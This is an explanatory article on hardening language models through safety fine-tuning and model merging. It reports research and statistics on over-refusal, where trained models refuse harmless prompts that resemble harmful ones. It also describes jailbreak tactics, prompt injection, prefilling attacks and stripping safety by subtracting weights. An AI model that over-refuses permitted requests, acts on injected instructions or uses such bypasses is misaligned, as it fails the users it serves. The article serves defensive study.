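# Safety fine-tuning and model merging as defences against adversarial attacks on language models

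## What the two methods change and which attacks they are meant to resist

Most developers train their large language models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, but people keep finding ways around that training. Safety fine-tuning and model merging are two methods of strengthening it, and both change the model itself, unlike filters and monitors. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further, on examples or rewards meant to make it refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Model merging uses arithmetic alone to combine two or more existing models of the same design into a new one.

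### Weights, aligned models and fine-tuning

Both methods change the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers and passes the result on. Those numbers are the weights, and a mid-sized model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, computing a loss (a score of how badly it did) and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

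Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection taken largely from the internet. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a common recipe for the later stages in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The developer first trains the model on well-written sample answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the first. A model that has had this sort of instruction and safety training is called an aligned model, whether or not it resists attacks. It is the usual starting point for hardening.

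Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on additional data, and safety fine-tuning is the kind that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define by its purpose of making the model safer. However many small steps a fine-tuning run takes, they add up to one number for each weight:

new weights = old weights + change

Merging depends on this because it turns the effect of a training run into something a developer can store, shrink, add to another model or remove again.

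Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less. It freezes the original weights and, for each table it modifies, trains two thin tables whose product has the same shape as the original and is added to it. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA addition of rank 8 consists of one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096. That makes 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% of the full count. However, LoRA can change that table in only eight independent directions, while full fine-tuning can change it in thousands. After training, the developer can add the product to the original weights, and the model then runs as fast as before.

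### Task vectors and the merging formula

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from, subtracted number by number. To apply it, one multiplies it by a merge coefficient, λ, and adds the result to the weights of a model with the same architecture. Adding it to the original starting model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A coefficient of 0.5 applies half the change, and a negative one pushes the model away from what the training taught. Ilharco and colleagues used negative coefficients to deliberately make models worse at a chosen task. They chose λ by trying values on held-out data, since the definition doesn't fix it.

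A safety vector is a task vector meant to isolate safety behaviour, usually a safer model's weights minus those of a less safe counterpart. But the subtraction captures every difference between the two models, so if the safer one also writes longer answers or apologises more, the vector will reflect that too.

Most merging methods fit one formula:

merged weights = base weights + sum of (coefficient × processed task vector)

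The merged model is θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁P(τ₁) + … + λₙP(τₙ), where θ is a full set of weights, each τ is a task vector, each λ is its coefficient and P is the processing applied to the vectors. The base is the model from which the task vectors were measured, and it may be only pre-trained or already aligned. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) defines the merged model in the simplest form, in which P leaves the vectors unchanged and each task has its own coefficient. The more elaborate algorithms surveyed in Song and Zheng's *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) differ mostly in P, which may discard part of each vector or resolve cases where two vectors would change a weight in opposite directions. The formula also covers plain averaging. If P does nothing and each of the n models has the coefficient 1/n, the base cancels out, leaving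 the mean of their weights.

Merging can undo some of the safety fine-tuning. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after safety fine-tuning and 0.47 after fine-tuning on mathematics. The task vectors at that position are +0.06 and −0.03. With both coefficients at 1, the merged weight is 0.53, so half of the safety change is lost. If the safety coefficient is lowered to 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50, the same as in the base model. A real merge repeats this sum for billions of weights, and only testing can show whether the losses fall on weights that matter for refusal.

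The formula needs tables of matching shape, so the models must share an architecture. To give a good result, they must also have been fine-tuned from the same trained model. Song and Zheng give two reasons for this second requirement.

Units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, as long as the connections on either side move with them. Two networks trained from different random starts will therefore have their units in unrelated orders, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tuning from shared weights tends to keep each unit in its original role.

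The other reason is distance. Picture the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights. Models fine-tuned from one ancestor usually stay in the same valley, so a point between them also has low loss, while independently trained models can sit in separate valleys with a ridge in the middle. For the average of two models, Song and Zheng state a bound:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × (distance between the models)²

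The constant L limits how sharply the loss landscape can curve. If the distance between the models doubles, the possible damage from averaging them quadruples. Models fine-tuned with very different settings can therefore end up too far apart to average well, even when they start from the same model.

The bound applies only to loss on the data being measured. A merged model can keep a low loss on mathematics and ordinary conversation but stop refusing harmful requests, and this will go unnoticed if refusals aren't measured too.

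### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and changes to the weights

The term "adversarial attack" covers several different situations. NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and the important cases for these two methods are attackers who control the prompt, other material the model reads, or the model's weights.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who needs only the chat window and writes a prompt to get help that the model was trained to refuse. NIST divides the manual techniques by the weakness they exploit. Some create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character without rules or to begin its answer by agreeing. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered, such as Morse code, Base64 or a less common language. A user can also split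 a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with hot-wiring a car. This last technique is hard for any method that changes the model's weights to stop, since each question on its own may deserve an answer.

Prompt injection turns the situation around. The user is honest, and the attacker has planted instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf: a web page, an email, a database record. Someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to forward a confidential file. The attack is possible because, as NIST notes, language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and keeps "direct prompt injection" for certain attacks by the user. The bare term is commonly used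 for the indirect kind.)

Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but under prompt injection it fails the user, who asked for something legitimate. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, therefore set three requirements for a defence: the model should not carry out the planted task, it should still finish the user's task, and it should work about as well as before when there is no attack. A model that stops working at the first suspicious sentence meets only the first requirement.

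The third attacker has the model's weights, or can change them through a fine-tuning service that the developer sells. A short training run on harmful questions paired with compliant answers may be enough to remove the model's refusals, with no need for a clever prompt. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot take them back.

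Ordinary safety fine-tuning is meant to resist jailbreaks and undisguised harmful requests. NIST lists safety training and adversarial training (training on attacks) among the measures against attacks by the user. Resisting prompt injection requires separate training data. He et al. describe a family of defences, including StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune a model to give less weight to commands found in retrieved material. A model trained only to refuse bomb-making questions does not learn to do this, and an injected command to forward a file does not look harmful in itself.

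Merging is meant to resist mostly the same attacks as ordinary safety fine-tuning, because it transfers refusal behaviour from one model to another. Adding a safety vector can also restore refusals that a company accidentally weakened by fine-tuning an aligned model for its own business. It does little against deliberate damage, because someone who can change the weights can train the repaired model again. If the unhardened version is also public, an attacker can remove the hardening without any training, by subtracting the unhardened weights from the hardened ones to find the change and then subtracting that change from the model.

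Neither method, in its basic form, protects a model from tampering by someone who has its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resistance to such tampering as a key research goal for open-weight models. It also calls for judging these models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning, but says that nobody yet knows how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

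### Measuring attack and usefulness

The standard measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. For prompt injection, the equivalent is the share of attacked runs in which the model completes the task the attacker planted.

The counterpart to the attack success rate is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. These refused requests often only sound harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Suppose a tester sends a hardened model 100 harmful prompts and it answers 8, then sends 100 harmless ones and it refuses 20. The attack success rate is 8% and the false refusal rate is 20%. A model that refuses everything would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so a low attack success rate means very little without the false refusal rate.

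The 8% figure describes one attempt per prompt, with the prompts that the tester happened to have, so it doesn't mean that an attacker fails 92% of the time. If every fresh attempt had an independent 8% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a good attacker learns from the failures, which makes matters worse for the defender.

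This is why it matters which kind of test produced a number. A static test uses the same fixed list of prompts for every model, so it is cheap to run, repeatable and fair for comparing two versions of a model. An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular model or defence. The attacker, a person or a program, tries a prompt, looks at the response, and revises whatever came closest until the attack succeeds or its budget runs out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only adaptive attacks can support a claim of robustness. They borrow this standard from computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has ample computing power.

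Nasr and colleagues distinguish adaptive attackers by what they can see: some have the weights and can compute which changes to a prompt would help, some see the probabilities behind each output, and some see only the finished text. An attack success rate therefore applies only to a particular model, attack, level of access and budget. A developer can learn from a static score that certain known attacks fail, but not how well a new one might work.

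Making a model more resistant to attack tends to make it less useful. With more training on refusals, or a larger coefficient on a safety vector, a model will tend to refuse more disguised harmful requests, but also more harmless requests that resemble them. Bengio and colleagues describe this possible trade-off as a challenge for policymakers as well as engineers. Changing the weights can also make a model worse at mathematics or code without making it refuse anything. A hardened model therefore has to be compared with the original on attack resistance, false refusals and general ability.

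Hardening a model usually begins with the training examples and the objective that scores the model's answers to them. How well this training generalises depends on what it changes inside the model, including how much the refusal behaviour depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Training against attacks then targets the disguised requests that the first round missed. Developers use merging to combine the resulting model with others, or to restore safety that fine-tuning for a task has weakened, and some alternate merging with further training. Tests have to be run on the final weights, because a score measured before the last merge describes a different model.

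## Choosing the training examples and the training objective

Safety fine-tuning begins with a policy that lists what the model should refuse. The developer then collects prompts, writes a target response for each, mixes these examples with general training data and trains the model. Many false refusals and successful jailbreaks result from choices made in these steps.

### From a policy to a training set

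Policies on what a model should refuse differ more than the usual bomb-making examples suggest. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a large public dataset whose harmful prompts include a request to diagnose a psychotic disorder from someone's symptoms. A company that sells a medical assistant might want its model to answer that request. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that they had to decide for themselves which requests were safe, and that other people might disagree. It is easier to debate the policy before training, because the model will learn the policy's mistakes along with the rest of it.

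The prompts should cover plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. Their grammatical form also matters. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions.

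For both datasets, a stronger model wrote the target responses. Reusing responses from older public datasets is easier but can work badly. In one example that Bianchi and colleagues found, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with the subject, which neither refuses nor explains anything. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of such data on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. After training on general data plus older public safety data, the model answered 66.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, compared with 59.1% when the training data contained no refusals. They suspect that the responses caused this, because people had only marked each one as the better of two, and both could have been poor.

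The general data maintains the model's ability to do ordinary tasks and teaches it to answer most requests. It also needs checking. Jiang and colleagues found that some responses in their general data began with a refusal and then complied, so they removed every example that contained a refusal.

### The supervised loss and the preference loss

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the target responses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, write the loss as follows:

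L_SFT(θ) = − Σ₍q,y₎ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | q, y_<t)

Here q is a prompt, y is its target response, yₜ is the token (a word or part of a word) at position t, and y_<t is everything in the response before it. Every token of every target response adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9, whereas at a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.1.

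The training loss is summed over the response tokens and leaves out the prompt. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), for example, mask the prompt tokens in *Beyond Safe Data*, so the model is trained to answer requests rather than write them. Every response token has the same weight, so the first few count no more than any others, even though they largely determine whether the model refuses.

Supervised training shows the model only what it should write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also uses a response that the model should avoid. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies. For a harmless look-alike, it is the other way round. The loss is:

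L_DPO(θ) = − average of log σ( β [ log(p_θ(y_w|x) / p_ref(y_w|x)) − log(p_θ(y_l|x) / p_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and p_ref comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as the preferred response's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. At the start, both logarithms are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal (the preferred response) about 148 times more likely and the harmful answer (the rejected one) about 148 times less likely, the logarithms are about 5 and −5. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

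The formula comes from the older recipe of training on a second model's rewards. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, if training maximises a reward r while penalising drift from the starting model, the best possible model has a known form:

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The term Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The usual model of human choice makes the probability of preferring y_w equal to σ of that difference. Combining the two gives the DPO loss, with no separate reward model to train. A smaller β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

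The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred refusal and the harmful answer, so it can fall while the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the harmful answer loses probability faster. A developer who uses DPO should therefore track both probabilities during training as well as the loss.

### How many safety examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* dates from when many open models had almost no safety training. Bianchi and colleagues checked one by hand and found that it gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones and used LoRA to train three models of 7 and 13 billion weights. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the 7B model scored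 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

False refusals did move. Bianchi and colleagues measured them with an early version of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It contained ten prompts of each of five types:

- words with two meanings, such as shooting a photo
- figures of speech, such as killing time
- harmless targets, such as killing weeds
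- real discrimination against nonsensical groups, such as a question about why black olives are weaker than men
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups, such as a question about why gay people can't travel through time.

With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training mix, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of these prompts.

Bianchi and colleagues attributed their models' over-refusal to a training set with too few harmless prompts like those in XSTest. Jiang and colleagues' WildJailbreak experiment supports this explanation. They trained a model on 200,000 safety examples, 40% of the training mix, but half of those examples were harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The model refused 8.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8.4% for the same model trained without safety data. The two experiments used different models and judges, but the gap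 between their results is large enough to suggest that the balance of the safety data matters more than its quantity.

### Disguised prompts and their harmless look-alikes

Bianchi and colleagues tested only undisguised requests and expected expert attackers to get past their models. To cover disguised requests, Jiang and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for users who had found ways around a model's refusals.

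They kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful responses from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 jailbreak tactics, then used GPT-4 to extend the list to about 5,700 distinct ones. Users' tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful material and making the request humorous.

GPT-4 next wrote 50,050 plain harmful prompts in 13 risk categories, and 50,050 harmless ones that resemble them in wording or topic. Language models then disguised each harmful prompt with two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and filters discarded results that had lost the harmful intent. This produced 82,728 disguised harmful prompts, each paired with the refusal written for its plain version. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same way produced 78,706 that look like jailbreaks but are harmless.

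The dataset includes those last prompts because a model can learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Jiang and colleagues showed this by training Llama 2 7B on different parts of the dataset, each time alongside general data. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Safety data in the mix | Plain harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless jailbreak look-alikes refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
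|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 |

Training on harmful prompts alone gave the best resistance to disguised requests, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked similar. XSTest barely detected this tendency to over-refuse, since its prompts are short and plain.

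The 1.7% for the full dataset makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. On an outside collection of human-written jailbreak templates, the attack success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. Teaching the model to resist disguised requests also took far more data than Bianchi and colleagues had needed for plain requests. The first 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but good results on both harmful and harmless prompts required up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples.

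Newer models still need disguised examples. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three reasoning models on 2,500 plainly harmful and 2,500 sensitive but harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak's test prompts, the share of unsafe or controversial answers fell from 77% to 65% for Qwen3-8B and stayed at 83% for a 7B model from DeepSeek. Training Qwen3-8B on 72,000 trick questions before the same safety data lowered its share to 41%. Few of these questions concern safety, but they have false premises or hidden catches, which Wang and colleagues think teach a model to look past the surface of a request. But the added training also raised XSTest refusals from 6% to 8%.

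Li and colleagues included WildJailbreak in the training data for a small model. The model refused nearly all direct requests but remained vulnerable to attacks that optimise the prompt or supply the first words of the answer.

### How the refusal is worded

A typical refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by a rationale. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what models learn from each part. They fine-tuned pre-trained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, varying only the safety responses. One version kept both parts, one kept only the statement, and one kept only the rationale. In a further version, the rationale named the requested action, for example by explaining that counterfeiting money is illegal, instead of using a generic phrase such as "this kind of behavior".

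The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the share of prompts the model complied with. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plain harmful requests, and the last column averages four jailbreak-style benchmarks.

| Safety responses in training | Harmless XSTest prompts (higher is better) | AdvBench (lower is better) | MaliciousInstruct (lower is better) | Jailbreak average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
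| Statement and rationale | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Request-specific rationale | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 | not reported |

Dropping the statement cut false refusals on XSTest from 61% to 29%. Harmful compliance rose from 0.02 to 0.06 on MaliciousInstruct, but did not rise on AdvBench or on the jailbreak average. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rise on MaliciousInstruct was from 0.00 to 0.02. Dropping the statement therefore seems to reduce safety only slightly. This is less certain for request-specific rationales, because the jailbreak comparison left them out and Mistral-7B's compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0.00 to 0.08 with them.

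The supervised loss may explain why a stock phrase does damage. When hundreds of responses open with the same words, the model can lower its loss by producing those words whenever a prompt contains something like "kill" or "steal", regardless of what the user wants. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal statement only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When that word was "money", compliance with harmless prompts about money fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Even a friendly opening, "Thank you for asking!", lowered XSTest compliance from 0.71 to 0.44 when it was put before every rationale. Using fifteen different refusal statements gave a compliance of 0.55, which was higher than with a single statement but lower than with none.

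Rationales cut to one sentence kept most of the benefit, so response length doesn't explain the result. The same pattern appeared with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models of about 70 billion weights. However, all the main experiments started from pre-trained models. An aligned model already tends to open its refusals with a stock phrase, and training on a few hundred rationales may not change that.

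### The cost in reasoning ability

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Safety fine-tuning can make them worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call a safety tax. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it as the drop in a model's average reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score has not dropped.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. The experiments started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that averaged 63.4% on three mathematics and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training on 1,000 direct refusals, each with a short, fixed chain of thought, cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also cut reasoning accuracy to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was made. With 1,000 longer safety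 reasoning traces from a dataset called SafeChain, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

These numbers are close to a worst case because Huang and colleagues trained for five rounds on safety data alone, with no mathematics or general examples to help maintain the model's other abilities. Half the prompts in Wang and colleagues' safety data were harmless, and average reasoning scores fell by only 0.9 to 1.7 points. Averages can still obscure larger drops on individual tests, such as Qwen3-4B's fall from 91.5% to 83.5% on one coding test.

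Fu and colleagues attribute part of the tax to the supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate every token of a fixed response, including the many that have nothing to do with refusing. They instead have the model generate its own response to each training prompt. A frozen copy of the model receives the same prompt with an added instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful or to help if it is harmless. At each token of the response, training pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. Training changes little where the two already agree, so most of the change falls on the early tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

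They compared this with supervised training on the same prompts, using responses the model had generated in advance. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average reasoning score was 51.7% before safety training, 44.3% after supervised training and 48.0% after the new method. Harmful answers fell from 65.9% to 19.0% with supervised training and to 15.4% with the new method. Across five models, the new method scored 3.0 points higher on reasoning than supervised training. On the largest Qwen model, it raised the average reasoning score above its starting value, but only because coding improved; mathematics and science scores fell slightly.

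The new method's resistance to attack was uneven. It did worse than supervised training on three of the five models against a program that keeps revising its prompts. On Qwen3-8B, human-written jailbreaks succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one jailbreak worked for 61.6% of the harmful requests.

Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores each response on whether it assesses the request's safety, avoids harmful content, stays consistent between reasoning and answer, and offers something useful. To protect reasoning, they compute one gradient (a direction of change for the weights) from safety examples, g_s, and another from reasoning examples, g_r. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

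corrected g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

With g_r = (0, 1) and g_s = (3, −1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The correction keeps the first component of the safety update and removes the second, which conflicted with reasoning. Sun and colleagues report better safety without loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion weights. The guarantee that the update won't harm reasoning is approximate, and it applies only to small steps and to the reasoning examples used. Sun and colleagues also favour reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, which preserves more of the safety update but leaves the most vulnerable skills less protected.

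### What speaks for each choice

Supervised fine-tuning is the natural starting point because it needs only one good response per prompt and little computing time. Huang and colleagues' runs on a 32-billion-weight model took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. DPO makes sense when the developer also has realistic bad responses, such as the model's own harmful answers and false refusals. It is unclear whether DPO makes models more resistant to jailbreaks than supervised fine-tuning does. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar prompts, and none of the experiments above compares the two methods on the same safety data.

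There is a good case for training a reasoning model on its own responses, as Fu and colleagues do. This takes more computing, because the model has to write new responses throughout training, and it works only if an instruction can already get the frozen copy to refuse. A developer who can't do this can at least mix in reasoning problems and avoid short, identical refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

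The evidence is strongest for including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, both plainly worded and written like jailbreaks. People who write fiction or set up role-play often write prompts that look like jailbreaks, though in a bank's customer service such prompts may be rare enough that refusing them does little harm. Rationales without a stock refusal are also worth trying, particularly when training starts from a pre-trained model. Their drawback is that the user never gets a plain "no". A product that needs one can put it at the end of the response, where Kim and Kim found that it caused fewer false refusals than at the beginning.

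## What safety fine-tuning changes inside the model

Safety fine-tuning can get a model to refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request while changing little inside it. Researchers have looked for the change in the weights, the activations (the numbers each layer passes on) and the probabilities of the output tokens. Their findings help explain why disguised requests get through and why further training can remove refusals.

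### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language so that they could control exactly what counted as unsafe. Each input combined a task with material to perform it on, and its safety depended on the combination. Real requests are similar. Designing a bicycle or writing a history of bombs is harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The researchers trained a small language model to carry out the tasks, then trained it to output a "null" symbol, representing a refusal, whenever the combination was unsafe. They did this with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and with unlearning, which also directly lowers the probability of the harmful response.

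They then subtracted the weights before safety fine-tuning from the weights after it, one table at a time. If ΔW is the difference for one table and x is the input to that layer, the new output is:

W_after x = W_before x + ΔW x

For safe inputs, ΔW x was close to zero, so the layer's output barely changed. For unsafe inputs, it was much larger and pointed in directions that the old weights hardly ever produced. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers. The activations for unsafe inputs also became more alike, with a single direction accounting for nearly 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs.

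A toy example shows how an attack can get around this. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and ΔW ignores the first and multiplies the second by 5. ΔW adds nothing to the output for a safe input of (1, 0), but adds 4 for an unsafe input of (0.6, 0.8), which is enough to cause a refusal. If an attacker disguises the unsafe request so that it becomes (1, 0.05), ΔW adds only 0.25 and the model answers.

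Jain and colleagues found this pattern when they attacked their small model. Some attacks mixed safe and unsafe material. Others replaced a familiar task symbol with an equivalent one that had never appeared in safety training, as a user might do by switching languages. Against the model trained with DPO, the success rate ranged from 31.5% for the weakest jailbreak to 97.2% for the strongest. Successful attacks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. The stronger the attack, the closer the similarity.

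Jain and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same safety data. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more widely than supervised fine-tuning did, and attacks on the resulting models were harder to construct. When they multiplied the ΔW from supervised fine-tuning by a number greater than 1 before adding it back, the model resisted jailbreaks much better and still performed well on safe inputs. In merging terms, they raised the merge coefficient on a safety vector.

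The evidence for this account is weaker in full-sized models. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, but there they compared pre-trained models with chat versions that had also learned to follow instructions. Some of the difference between the pre-trained and chat models may therefore be unrelated to safety.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

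A model can also look safe because training has changed only how its answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the pre-trained Llama-2 7B, which has no safety training, to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pre-trained model had already learned that text which starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making those opening words likely.

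To test whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They fed each answer to an aligned model and its pre-trained version, one token at a time, and at each position k compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every possible next token:

D_KL( p_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the pre-trained model would have.

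The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. But if an attacker can get the first token written some other way, the rest still follows with probability 0.9. Qi and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 42.1% by supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% by supplying 40. Jailbreaks that push a model to open with "Sure, here is" exploit the same weakness through the prompt.

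Ordinary training does little to change the model's behaviour beyond the opening of a response. People who write sample answers do not write ones that begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

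Qi and colleagues' remedy was to write those beginnings into the training data. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained the model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer:

L(θ) = α · average of [−log p_θ(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · average of [−log p_θ(y′ | x′)]

In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. In the other half k was a random number from 1 to 100, so the response might start on the first step of a recipe and break off mid-sentence to refuse. The second term trains the model on harmless requests x′, with its own earlier responses y′ as targets, which preserves its normal behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and started from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

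| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string added to the prompt (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised string added to the prompt (AdvBench requests) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3 | 1.0 |

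After recovery training, attacks that supply the beginning of the model's answer, which closely resemble the training examples, worked less than 5% of the time. Almost a fifth of the attacks with an optimised string still worked. The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older one, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, AlpacaEval does not test for false refusals, and a model that has learned to break off in the middle of an answer could plausibly do so when it should not.

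Changing the order of training can also extend its effect further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe response. It also better resisted attacks in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the response.

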